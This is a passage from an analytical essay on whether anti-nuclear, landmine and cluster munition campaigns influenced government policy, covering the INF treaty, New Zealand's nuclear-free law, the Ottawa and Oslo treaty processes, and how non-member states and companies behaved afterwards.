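The freeze campaign may also have encouraged a new weapons programme. On 23 March 1983, a week after the House opened its debate on the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a missile shield that he said could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Freeze leaders regarded it as a new arms race in space. Santese argues that the speech was partly an attempt to take over the movement's language, and notes that activists found it hard to organise against something that was still only research. The timing is consistent with the campaign having influenced the speech, but Reagan had been interested in missile defence since before he became president.

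The clearest case of a protesters' slogan leading to a treaty came from Europe. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of new American missiles there if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* quotes several officials who say that the designers of this "zero option" expected Moscow to refuse, which would let deployment go ahead. Reagan recalled that the idea "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands were protesting. Richard Burt, a State Department official, told an activist that the administration had taken the idea from the protesters' banners.

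The Soviet Union did refuse, and the American missiles arrived in 1983. Four years later its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to remove all such missiles, and Reagan could hardly reject his own offer. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, including some the United States had only recently deployed. European protest passes the test for influence on the original offer because officials named it as a reason for making the offer. The American freeze campaign deserves less credit because the administration worried more about protest in Europe until the end of 1981.

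Protest doesn't explain why the Soviet Union changed its position. Gorbachev's arrival in March 1985 fits the timing of the Soviet concessions better than Reagan's military build-up does. Yuri Andropov, who led the country two leaders before Gorbachev, faced the same build-up, and his government walked out of the missile talks in November 1983. Supporters of the build-up still say that it forced Moscow to make concessions. They can point to a secret directive from January 1983, which combined military pressure with negotiation, and to Reagan's more conciliatory tone a year later, once his military budgets had grown. Gorbachev credited antiwar organisations, among others, but he did so in an interview with an American newspaper while he was courting Western opinion.

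The START treaty, signed in 1991, is even weaker evidence that the movement changed policy. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that both superpowers approached the negotiations competitively rather than from a shared idea of stability. By then the public campaign for a freeze had been out of the news for years.

### New Zealand closes its ports

In New Zealand, the anti-nuclear movement won a national law. The country had no nuclear weapons, but it was allied with the United States and Australia under the ANZUS treaty, and American warships visited its ports. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship was carrying nuclear weapons.

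New Zealand's local campaign began in October 1980, when a visit by the American destroyer Turner Joy prompted 700 people in Nelson to sign a petition for a nuclear-free city. A council committee voted not to send the petition to the full council, according to The Prow's *The Path to Nuclear Free Nelson*. Devonport, home of the country's navy, became the first nuclear-free council in March 1981, and Christchurch became the first nuclear-free city in 1982. The organiser Larry Ross then promoted the idea to councils nationwide with posters, stickers and a sample declaration, according to the Disarmament and Security Centre's *Nuclear Free Zones Campaign*. By 1984, more than 60% of New Zealanders lived in a nuclear-free locality.

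In June 1984 a bill for a national ban failed in New Zealand's parliament by one vote. Marilyn Waring, a government MP who supported the ban, said her party could no longer rely on her vote, and the prime minister, Robert Muldoon, called an early election. In July he lost to David Lange's Labour Party, which had promised to exclude nuclear ships.

It is hard to say how much the councils contributed. Labour had opposed nuclear ships since the 1970s, before any council declared itself nuclear-free, and the economy was also a major election issue. But the declarations showed that opposition had spread well beyond peace groups and large cities. They may have mattered more for the ban's survival than for its adoption, since the conservative National Party accepted the ban in 1990 after opposing it for several years.

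Lange's government faced its first real test when the United States asked to send the destroyer USS Buchanan. The ship was probably not carrying nuclear weapons, but the United States would not confirm this, and New Zealand refused the visit in February 1985. The United States cancelled military exercises, cut back the intelligence it shared, and in August 1986 suspended its security obligations to New Zealand. It did not impose trade sanctions.

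New Zealand put the policy into law in June 1987 with the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act, which bans nuclear weapons from the country and nuclear-powered ships from its internal waters. The prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it is carrying no nuclear weapons, and can make that judgement without any statement from the US government.

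New Zealand's ban was therefore a serious commitment. Polls had found that most people wanted to keep nuclear ships out but also wanted to stay in ANZUS, and the government gave up much of the alliance to keep its promise. The United States punished New Zealand for the ban, partly because American officials feared that other allies would follow its example.

The US Navy still refused to confirm or deny whether its ships carried nuclear weapons, and it used other ports. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the Navy would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, which ended most of the practical dispute. Difficulties over port visits may have made these weapons less useful to the Navy. But Bush acted a few weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, cited changes in the Soviet Union as his reason, and asked the Soviets to do the same. The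 public record doesn't show that New Zealand influenced US policy. The first American warship to visit New Zealand after the dispute came in 2016, under New Zealand's rules.

### Mayors and pension funds

Mayors for Peace, the largest city network against nuclear weapons, still operates. Takeshi Araki, the mayor of Hiroshima, founded it in 1982. Mayors who join must support the elimination of nuclear weapons, which the network aimed to achieve by 2020. It had over 7,000 member cities in more than 160 countries by June 2016, including 313 in the United States, according to the Future of Life Institute's *U.S. Conference of Mayors Supports Cambridge Nuclear Divestment*.

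The membership has since grown to more than 8,000, but the deadline has passed and about 12,000 nuclear warheads remain, down from over 15,000 in 2016. Most of the decline came from the United States and Russia dismantling weapons they had already retired, which they would very likely have done without the mayors.

The US Conference of Mayors, which represents more than 1,400 cities, has long passed resolutions supporting Mayors for Peace. In 2016 it unanimously called on the next president to pursue diplomacy with other nuclear-armed states, join negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons, and spend less on them. The next president, Donald Trump, continued the modernisation programme, added a lower-yield warhead for submarines, and took the United States out of the INF Treaty. The mayors had no means of penalising him for ignoring their resolution.

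A newer campaign, Back from the Brink, asks American towns and states to call on the United States to renounce the first use of nuclear weapons, end the president's sole authority to launch them, take them off high alert, cancel plans to replace them, and negotiate their elimination. Dozens of places have agreed. Back from the Brink reported that one town's council unanimously passed a resolution its chair had drafted with local volunteers. None of the five demands is American policy. The ICAN Cities Appeal asks cities to support the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and supporting that treaty isn't American policy either.

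Cambridge took up the subject again in 2016, when its council decided unanimously to withdraw the city's $1 billion pension fund from companies that make nuclear weapons systems. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2025 statement on superintelligence, publicised the decision. Divestment goes further than a resolution because a city controls some money, but the sums were small. If 2% of the fund was in such companies, the sale would have come to $20 million, while the federal government planned to spend $1 trillion on new nuclear weapons over three decades. Other investors could buy the shares, and there is no sign that any manufacturer changed its plans. Draper still has its headquarters in Cambridge and still works on the guidance system for Trident.

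## How did national bans on landmines and cluster munitions become treaties?

Campaigns against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions did better than the nuclear campaigns of the 1980s, most of which did not get the policies they asked for. Governments concluded a treaty banning antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and another banning cluster munitions in 2008, although the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In both cases, a few countries banned the weapon at home early on, and sympathetic governments negotiated the treaty outside the international bodies where a major power could block it.

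### Belgium's ban on landmines

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after a war has ended. Six aid and human rights organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. That month the US Congress halted American exports of these mines for a year, at the urging of Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans. In August 1994 the Italian Senate told its government to end the production and export of mines, although Italy was one of the world's main exporters.

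Governments first took up the problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from 1980. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its members began revising their rules on mines in Vienna in September 1995 and finished in May 1996. The new rules still let armies use antipersonnel mines under certain conditions. For example, metal detectors had to be able to find the mines.

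Belgium had gone much further by then. Its ban began as a bill from a group of senators, Lallemand and Dardenne's *Proposition de loi relative aux mines anti-personnel* (1994), which argued that mines hit soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, even after the fighting stopped. The resulting act of 9 March 1995 made Belgium the first country with a comprehensive ban, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*. For five years, with the option of renewal, nobody in Belgium, including the army, could use, acquire or supply antipersonnel mines.

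Coveliers (1995) recorded the defence ministry's objections in *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen*, a report for the parliamentary committee that examined the bill. The ministry's representative argued that a ban would put Belgian soldiers at risk and break ranks with NATO, since President Clinton wanted to eliminate mines only in the long term. He added that a Belgian law would solve nothing in Cambodia, where fighters had scattered mines without marking them. The committee still approved the bill unanimously. Several members disliked the five-year limit but accepted it to avoid delay, because they wanted Belgium to set an example before the CCW review opened that September.

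Belgium's army then owned 340,000 antipersonnel mines, and the ministry planned to destroy only a little over 100,000 at first. One member replied that a few hundred would be enough to train mine-clearance teams. A further act in June 1996 required the state to destroy its existing mines, according to the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 17 October 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Belgium* (1996).

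### Canada sets a deadline

Canada invited governments interested in a landmine ban to Ottawa in October 1996. Fifty took part and 24 observed, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. The United States was one of the fifty and pledged to work towards a ban but would not accept a deadline, according to the Wilson Center. At the closing session the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting every country to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. *The Ottawa Process*, a paper on lessons for campaigners, notes that many of the government representatives present criticised him for the invitation.

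In November a UN committee voted 141–0, with ten abstentions, for a resolution urging states to conclude a ban as soon as possible, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*. The resolution was easy for governments to support because it set no date or place for the negotiations. Several of them wanted to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus. If they had succeeded, a government could have claimed to support a ban for years while the talks made no progress.

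Axworthy's deadline made that harder. Austria circulated three complete drafts in about six months, and in June 1997 governments that wanted a ban endorsed a declaration in Brussels. Only these governments could take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo that September. This kept out governments that rejected a ban altogether, but not those that accepted one in principle and wanted exceptions.

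### Why the United States left

The United States announced on 18 August that it would take full part in Oslo, but it wanted exceptions. Velin (1997) reported in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that it wanted to keep using antipersonnel mines in Korea, where its forces helped to defend the South, and to be free to leave the treaty if attacked. It also wanted to keep a weapon that scatters antitank and antipersonnel mines together, which makes it harder for enemy soldiers to clear a path for their tanks. A long delay before the ban took effect might have met some of these aims.

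The mixed weapon led to an argument over definitions. The draft allowed antitank mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine. American negotiators proposed counting an antipersonnel mine as an anti-handling device if it lay "near" an antitank mine. Another negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The conference rejected the proposal. It also left out the word "primarily", which the CCW rules had used to limit the definition of antipersonnel mines to those designed mainly to explode near a person.

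The treaty's terms were almost the opposite of what the United States had asked for. The treaty forbids antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations, so no state can exempt itself from a clause. A state may leave after six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

Most other delegations had little reason to compromise. Heavily mined countries wanted a clear and early ban. Delegates also expected China and Russia to refuse any unambiguous treaty, so a weaker text would probably have gained only the United States. The rules let the conference adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority, which meant up to 60 votes among 90 participants. African states, which opposed exceptions, made up about a third of the conference, so they needed few allies, if any, to stop the American amendments. In a consensus forum, the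 United States could have blocked the treaty by itself.

The conference never voted. Its South African chairman, Jacob Selebi, judged where most delegations stood, and the delegations knew how a vote would turn out. Late in the negotiations, the Canadian prime minister called Clinton about dropping every American demand except the delay, an idea that the ICBL and the governments most committed to a ban denounced. The United States withdrew on the last working day, when it was clear it would lose.

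The treaty's supporters did compromise on verification. Germany wanted inspections close to those of ordinary arms control, while Mexico at first opposed any verification. Under the final text, states report on themselves, other states may ask for clarification, and a majority can send a fact-finding mission. Maresca (2009), in *A Global Ban on Landmines*, counts 121 states at the signing in Ottawa in December 1997, though the usual figure is 122. The treaty took effect in March 1999, after forty of them had ratified it.

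### Lebanon and the Oslo Process

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that releases smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some do not explode on landing and then act much like mines. Belgium's parliament banned cluster munitions in early 2006 by treating them as equivalent to antipersonnel mines, according to AgenSIR's *Belgium*. One member of the 1995 committee had thought the mine law already covered submunitions, but the new law made the ban explicit. The Belgian Foreign Ministry describes it as the first national ban on these weapons. In March 2007 Belgium also became the first country to ban investment in companies that make them, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor.

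Belgium passed its ban months before the war that persuaded other governments to act. In July and August 2006 Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, and UN clearance staff estimated that up to a million submunitions were left unexploded. That November about 30 countries asked the CCW to address the problem, but its members agreed only to more expert talks. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded by announcing a separate conference (Borrie, 2008, *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*).

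In February 2007, 46 of the 49 states that met in Oslo pledged to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording allowed France, Germany and Britain, all of which had used or produced cluster munitions, to join before anyone had settled which of their weapons were unacceptable. Norway led the Oslo Process with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. By December 2007, 138 countries had registered for its conference in Vienna.

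Meanwhile the United States, which had stayed out of the Oslo process, began to support talks in the CCW. In November 2007 the CCW's members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, without committing to a treaty. Their one-page working definition soon had 40 sets of square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and could be read in more than 50 ways. Some observers suspected that the United States had changed its position to draw governments away from Oslo.

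Stephen Mull of the US State Department defended the CCW in May 2008, telling journalists that a treaty would not solve the humanitarian problem unless all the main producers and users agreed to it. Borrie answers that the Oslo Process existed because those countries had failed to agree in the CCW. If they would accept only weak rules there, other governments had to choose between a weak treaty with the major powers and a strong one without them.

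### What counts as a cluster munition?

The planned treaty would ban any weapon that met its definition of a cluster munition. A group of states, mostly American allies, who called themselves "like-minded", tried to exempt weapons they owned or wanted to buy. They proposed exempting munitions that had few submunitions, were fired directly at a target, or destroyed themselves if they failed to explode. Other states, which the organisers nicknamed the "teetotallers", wanted no exemption for any explosive submunition. Many of them were developing countries.

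The argument over self-destruction depended partly on the M85, a submunition that several of the like-minded states owned and that Israel had used extensively in Lebanon. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the charity Norwegian People's Aid and a British bomb-disposal expert compared Norwegian test results with what clearance teams had found there. Manufacturers had claimed that about 1% would fail, but roughly 10% had failed in the field. The team presented its report in Vienna, and Borrie thinks it made a strong impression on the delegates.

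Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador in charge of the definition of a cluster munition, went through the proposed exemptions one by one in open meetings and asked what each would mean for civilians. The text agreed in Dublin in May 2008 exempts a weapon only if it has fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic systems to destroy and deactivate itself.

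This compromise allowed Germany to keep its SMArt 155 shell, and France and Sweden to keep their BONUS shell, because both shells use sensors to find individual vehicles. But it banned the M85 and nearly every cluster munition that armies had used until then. The like-minded states also dropped their request for a transition period in which they could keep using banned weapons.

### Fighting alongside allies outside the treaty

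Allies of the United States worried that their soldiers might break the law by joining operations in which American forces used cluster munitions. The US government encouraged this worry, and Mull even claimed that the draft would stop American warships from helping with disaster relief in member countries, because most US units carried such weapons. Article 21 of the treaty therefore lets members take part in military operations with non-members, as long as the members don't use cluster munitions themselves. The Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaigners' umbrella group, sharply criticised the article.

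The United States probably kept cluster munitions at bases on British territory, such as Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, for which Britain was legally responsible. So British diplomats asked for a clause letting treaty members host states that stockpiled or used the weapons. Many delegations saw the clause as a loophole, and the conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, left it out of his final text.

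Britain accepted the text even though its delegation had fought until the second week of the conference to keep the M73, a rocket fired from Apache helicopters. On 19 May several retired British generals had called in *The Times* for the government to give up all its cluster munitions, and the British press was following the negotiations closely. On 28 May Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster munitions, including those in service, to secure "as strong a Convention as possible". This meets most of the test for influence, because at the height of the pressure Britain gave up a weapon it had been defending, although showing which pressure mattered would require its internal papers. On 30 May, 107 governments adopted the treaty.

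### What governments added to the campaigns

In both cases, campaigners collected much of the evidence and brought survivors to the negotiations. But they could not convene a treaty conference or choose its rules. The host governments did that, and their chairs controlled which text delegates worked from. At a meeting in Wellington in February 2008, the like-minded states tried to rewrite the draft treaty. MacKay put their proposals in a separate compendium instead, and the draft rules for Dublin made his text the "basic proposal". In a vote, anyone who wanted to change that text would have needed a majority. The G20, where Burnham hopes to agree his Manchester Compact on AI, works by consensus and includes both the United States and China.

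Norway and other governments also funded independent research that, according to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), helped change how diplomats discussed cluster munitions. Borrie is not impartial, since Norway also funded his book and he had earlier worked on disarmament for New Zealand. Still, the M85 report is a good example of what the money could achieve, because few campaigns could have obtained a government's weapons tests.

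National laws offered other countries a model, but the treaties did not simply copy Belgium's. Austria, which wrote the drafts of the mine treaty, had recently banned mines at home. It banned cluster munitions by law in December 2007, the month it hosted the Vienna conference. A government that has passed its own ban has already decided on definitions and exceptions. Belgium's 1995 act, for instance, let the army keep acquiring mines to train clearance teams, and the 1997 treaty has a similar exception.

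Legislators mattered most at the beginning. Belgian senators and deputies overrode a defence ministry that would probably not have proposed a ban itself. After that, the treaties depended mostly on foreign ministers and diplomats. The British MPs who want a treaty on superintelligence have not yet found a minister willing to invite other countries to negotiate one.

### Other causes, and what the treaties cost

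Circumstances also helped the campaigns. In the spring of 1997, Britain and France elected governments that were more willing to ban landmines. Princess Diana drew great attention to mine victims that year and died the day before the Oslo negotiations opened. The Cold War was over, and many European armies no longer expected to defend their borders with minefields. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) lists uncertainty about policy among the conditions for a successful security campaign, along with money, partners and the chance to present the issue differently.

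Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, gives campaigners more of the credit. He argues that they turned mines from a military matter into a humanitarian one by connecting them to the older rule that armies must distinguish between soldiers and civilians. The burden of proof then moved from campaigners to governments, which had to justify keeping mines. The negotiations in Oslo support this, since American and British delegates tried and failed to keep the treaty's preamble from implying that mines were indiscriminate by nature.

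Even poor data on victims helped the campaign. Campaigners often cited an estimate of 100 million mines in the ground, which was probably far too high, but doctors and clearance teams could easily show that mines were maiming civilians in Cambodia and Angola. The Red Cross commissioned a military study of 26 conflicts, published in 1996, which found no case where antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. That April, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible.

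Giving up mines may have been easy if soldiers thought so little of them. Belgium had stopped producing mines in 1990 and banned their transfer in 1993, so its 1995 law took no business from Belgian manufacturers. *The Ottawa Process* says that Canada considered practicality as well as glory when it chose its campaign. Many signers had few or no mines or cluster munitions, and countries that relied on them could stay away. Both treaties were therefore shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, for most of their members.

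Bower (2017), in *Norms Without the Great Powers*, partly agrees. He compares the mine ban with the International Criminal Court, which middle powers also created over American objections. He describes the mine ban as a "comparatively modest intrusion" on the powers of states (quoted in E-International Relations' *Review* of the book), and finds that it has changed conduct more than the court has. But he doesn't think the ban's modest demands explain everything, and he argues that a treaty can also change what governments consider acceptable, including some that never joined.

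Some signers gave up weapons they valued. Belgium's defence ministry had wanted to keep most of its mines. Britain gave up the M73, and when France signed the cluster munition treaty, it withdrew from service its Ogre artillery shell, which carried 63 submunitions. These were wealthy countries with other weapons and a powerful ally, so they could do without these. South Korea, which faced a large hostile army across a mined border, signed neither treaty.

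## Did the powers that stayed out of those treaties change their conduct?

Neither treaty binds the United States, Russia or China, so the treaties can only affect them through stigma, allies or the example of other countries. American forces use both weapons far less than they once did. Russia has used both heavily in Ukraine, and China is not confirmed to have used either since the treaties. But much of the American and Chinese restraint on landmines began before governments negotiated the mine ban, and the United States has recently abandoned part of its restraint.

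### American landmines

The United States had exported millions of antipersonnel mines in the quarter-century before Senator Leahy's moratorium stopped exports in October 1992. A year later the Senate voted 100–0 to extend the moratorium by three years, and in January 1997 President Clinton announced a permanent halt to exports. American companies also stopped making these mines in 1997. All of this happened before any country signed the mine ban treaty in December of that year, so the treaty can't have caused it, though the campaign for a ban may have helped. Unlike the British MPs calling for a ban on superintelligence, Leahy could write laws for the country whose conduct he wanted to change.

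The United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty but has since cut its stockpile and made almost no use of antipersonnel mines. American forces scattered about 28,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War but have used them only once since, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). The stockpile fell from more than ten million to about three million by 2014, though official policy has changed with almost every president.

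| Year | President | Policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–98 | Clinton | Gave up persistent mines (those that stay active indefinitely) outside Korea; aimed to join the treaty by 2006 if alternatives were ready |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Dropped the aim of joining; kept self-destructing mines for use anywhere; gave up persistent ones after 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama | No production or purchases, and no use outside Korea; aimed to join eventually |
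| 2020 | Trump | Allowed production and use anywhere, on the authority of regional commanders |
| 2022 | Biden | Restored most of Obama's limits |
| 2025 | Trump | Removed the geographic limits again and returned authority to commanders |

The treaty clearly influenced what Obama and Biden said they wanted. Just Security reported that in 2014 the Obama administration said it was "diligently" looking for solutions that would let the United States join. But both presidents made an exception for Korea, the one place where American generals had a specific plan for using mines. Giving up mines everywhere else was a small sacrifice while American forces were mainly fighting insurgents. When Trump cancelled Obama's policy in 2020, the White House argued that the restrictions could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage" in a future war.

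Biden's own restraint ended in November 2024, when he approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine, a treaty member that had promised never to acquire them. It was the first American export of these mines in 32 years. His defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that the Ukrainians needed something to slow the Russian advance (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). Officials called the decision a limited exception to their policy on transfers.

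On 2 December 2025 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replaced Biden's landmine rules with interim ones. His memo, published by the Department of War (2025), lets commanders use landmines without geographic limits and stops the armed forces from destroying mines that still work. It also orders a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days. The memo keeps the ban on persistent mines. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days of being laid and have a backup feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails. These rules are stricter in some respects than the international ones the United States has accepted.

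The limit on persistent mines is the only one that every president since Clinton has kept in some form. Clinton adopted it in May 1996, more than a year before the treaty, when the armed forces already had self-destructing mines to use instead. Limits closer to the treaty's terms lasted six years under Obama's policy and a little over three under Biden's.

American mines appeared in Iran in March 2026. Four experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) identified BLU-91/B antitank mines in photographs from outside Shiraz. The treaty allows antitank mines, but aircraft drop this type from the Gator system, which is designed to scatter antipersonnel mines as well (Human Rights Watch, *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran*, 2026). American negotiators had tried to protect this sort of mixed weapon in Oslo in 1997. If the Air Force left out the antipersonnel mines, that would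 be a small sign of continuing restraint, but photographs of some of the mines can't establish what else it dropped.

### American cluster munitions

The change in use is even larger for cluster munitions. The United States dropped huge numbers of them on Laos and Vietnam, and used them again in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British forces together used nearly 13,000, most of them American, containing almost two million submunitions. Since governments adopted the treaty in 2008, the only confirmed American use has been one strike in Yemen in 2009, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). Researchers for the campaigners' annual Cluster Munition Monitor could not verify allegations that Israel, the United States or both used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026, according to The National's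 *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026).

American policy on cluster munitions also began to change before the treaty. In January 2001 the Pentagon decided that no more than 1% of the submunitions in future weapons should fail to explode. In December 2007, while other governments were negotiating the ban, Congress stopped exports of cluster munitions with a higher failure rate. In June 2008, about three weeks after diplomats agreed on the treaty in Dublin, Defense Secretary Robert Gates applied the 1% standard to the use of existing stocks, with a deadline of the end of 2018.

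Gates's decision is the best evidence that the treaty influenced the United States. The timing fits, and his policy would have taken away most of the American stockpile, which the armed forces still valued. But the policy set a deadline ten years away, and in November 2017, with about a year to go, the Pentagon postponed it indefinitely because it didn't have enough reliable replacements. Officials can easily make a promise with a distant deadline, and they will rarely be in office when it falls due.

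In July 2023 Biden waived the export limit and began sending cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary ones. Ukrinform's *Pentagon announces new assistance package to Ukraine containing cluster munitions* reported that the first were part of an $800 million package. Britain, Canada, Spain and other treaty members said they disagreed with using the weapons, but none of them penalized the United States for the decision, and several more shipments followed.

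The United States has since moved further from the treaty. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to produce cluster munitions for the United States, a deal worth at least $210 million according to media reports cited by Human Rights Watch. That December the United States voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest Cluster Munition Monitor, lists Russia as the only other state to vote against it. Of the 138 states that voted in favour, 25 were outside the treaty.

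Türkiye, another non-member, may be about to break a promise. It had long said it would neither use nor transfer cluster munitions, according to Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US Congress records show*. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress that Türkiye wanted to send American-made ones to Ukraine. They include 47,000 artillery shells holding about 8.5 million submunitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). Congress did not object within the 15 days allowed, but bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine* reported that talks on the sale were still going on afterwards. One of the companies involved is from Bulgaria, a treaty member, so the sale could also put Bulgaria in breach.

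### Russia and China

Russia's conduct has barely improved. It suspended exports of the most dangerous antipersonnel mines in 1994, before the 1997 treaty, and by 2004 it had reduced its stock to an official 26.5 million. But it laid mines in both of its wars in Chechnya, one before the treaty and one after, and since 2022 it has used more than a dozen types in Ukraine. Russia developed one of these, the POM-3, which detects footsteps through the ground, well after 1997, so its officials evidently still thought antipersonnel mines were useful after most of the world had banned them.

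Russia's record on cluster munitions is similar. It used them in Chechnya in the 1990s, in Georgia in August 2008, in Syria alongside government forces, and throughout its invasion of Ukraine. It still produces them, and The National reports evidence that it has also received some from North Korea. Russian officials denied using them in Georgia and Syria. Finnemore and Sikkink would probably take such denials as a sign that a norm exists, but the denials did not protect the people being bombed.

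China is harder to judge because it has fought no major war since these treaties. It laid large numbers of mines along its border with Vietnam during and after the war of 1979, and was one of the world's largest mine producers and exporters. In April 1996 it stopped exporting mines that did not meet the revised rules of the CCW, where it had a veto. It says it has exported no antipersonnel mines since then. Outside estimates once put its stock at 110 million, but China has more recently given a figure below five million. It has cleared the mines from much of the Vietnamese border.

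China's export decision came before the treaty and followed from rules that China had helped to write. The wider campaign, which had put landmines on the CCW's agenda, may have influenced the decision, but no public Chinese records show whether it did. China's military is not known to have used cluster munitions, although Hezbollah fired Chinese-made ones into Israel in 2006. China is still among nine countries where researchers found evidence of new production in 2025 and 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026).

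### Did the norm affect other non-members?

Campaigners have a better case when they look beyond the three powers. Monitors found about fifteen governments using antipersonnel mines in 1999 and only two, Russia and Myanmar, ten years later. Some of the governments that stopped had never joined the treaty. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the latest Landmine Monitor reports new use by Ukraine, a treaty member, and by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, which are not members. State exports of antipersonnel mines had also nearly stopped before the American shipments to Ukraine.

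It is difficult to tell how much of this decline the treaty caused. Only about 35 states remain outside the mine ban, and in most years few of them are at war. Several wars ended around 2000, and a government that is not fighting has little reason to lay mines. A convincing statistical study would need to compare non-members in similar wars before and after 1997, and there are probably too few such wars for a clear result. Bower, who thinks the mine ban influenced non-members, relies mainly on their policies and statements. These are useful evidence of a norm, but the American record shows that policies can change quickly.

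### Companies and investors

Companies were often easier to influence than governments. In 1997 Human Rights Watch contacted 47 American companies that had helped make antipersonnel mines or their parts. Seventeen, including Motorola, promised to stop. A similar number refused, including General Electric, Lockheed Martin and Alliant Techsystems, one of the main mine contractors. For an electronics company, parts that ended up in mines made up a tiny share of sales and were embarrassing if discovered. The Pentagon had almost stopped ordering the mines by then, so the companies that promised to stop probably gave up even less business than it seemed.

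Textron's decision in August 2016 to stop making cluster munitions was more significant. Textron was the last American company producing them, and peace activists had been protesting regularly outside its headquarters in Rhode Island. Its weapon, the CBU-105, had also become a political problem because Saudi Arabia was using it in Yemen. The Obama administration suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia in May, and in June the House of Representatives came within twelve votes of banning the deliveries. Textron blamed falling orders and a political environment that made it hard to get approval for foreign sales.

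Textron's exit comes close to passing the test for influence, at least for a company. Textron gave up a product it had been willing to defend and named political pressure as one of its reasons. But the pressure worked mainly by depriving Textron of customers, and it came from American officials and legislators as well as activists. In this case stigma delayed production and moved it abroad. The United States had no domestic manufacturer for a while and has now turned to Israel, which had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped.

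Investors have also withdrawn, partly because some governments require it. At least ten countries have followed Belgium in banning investment in cluster munitions, including the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Switzerland and New Zealand. The Dutch peace group PAX found 158 financial institutions investing $28 billion in producers in 2016, and 88 investing $9 billion two years later. Much of the fall came from Textron and another American company leaving the business. The producers still on PAX's list were in Brazil, China, India and South Korea, where state orders mattered more to them than investment from European pension funds.

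Foreign investors had some influence even in South Korea, which stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty. In 2020 the Hanwha group moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company, which made Hanwha itself acceptable to more investors, but South Korea still makes the weapons. An AI company couldn't solve the same problem as easily by spinning off its frontier research, because most people invest in it for that research.

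### What the monitors found in 2025

Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reported that at least 1,955 of them died. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602. Many of the Syrians had returned home after the Assad government fell, so a rise in casualties doesn't always mean that armies are laying more mines. The annual total fell from above 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 by 2013.

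Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties, and old submunitions caused the rest. Ukraine had 927 casualties. Neither Russia nor Ukraine belongs to the cluster munition treaty, so the figures are stronger evidence of the treaty's limited reach than of failure among its members.

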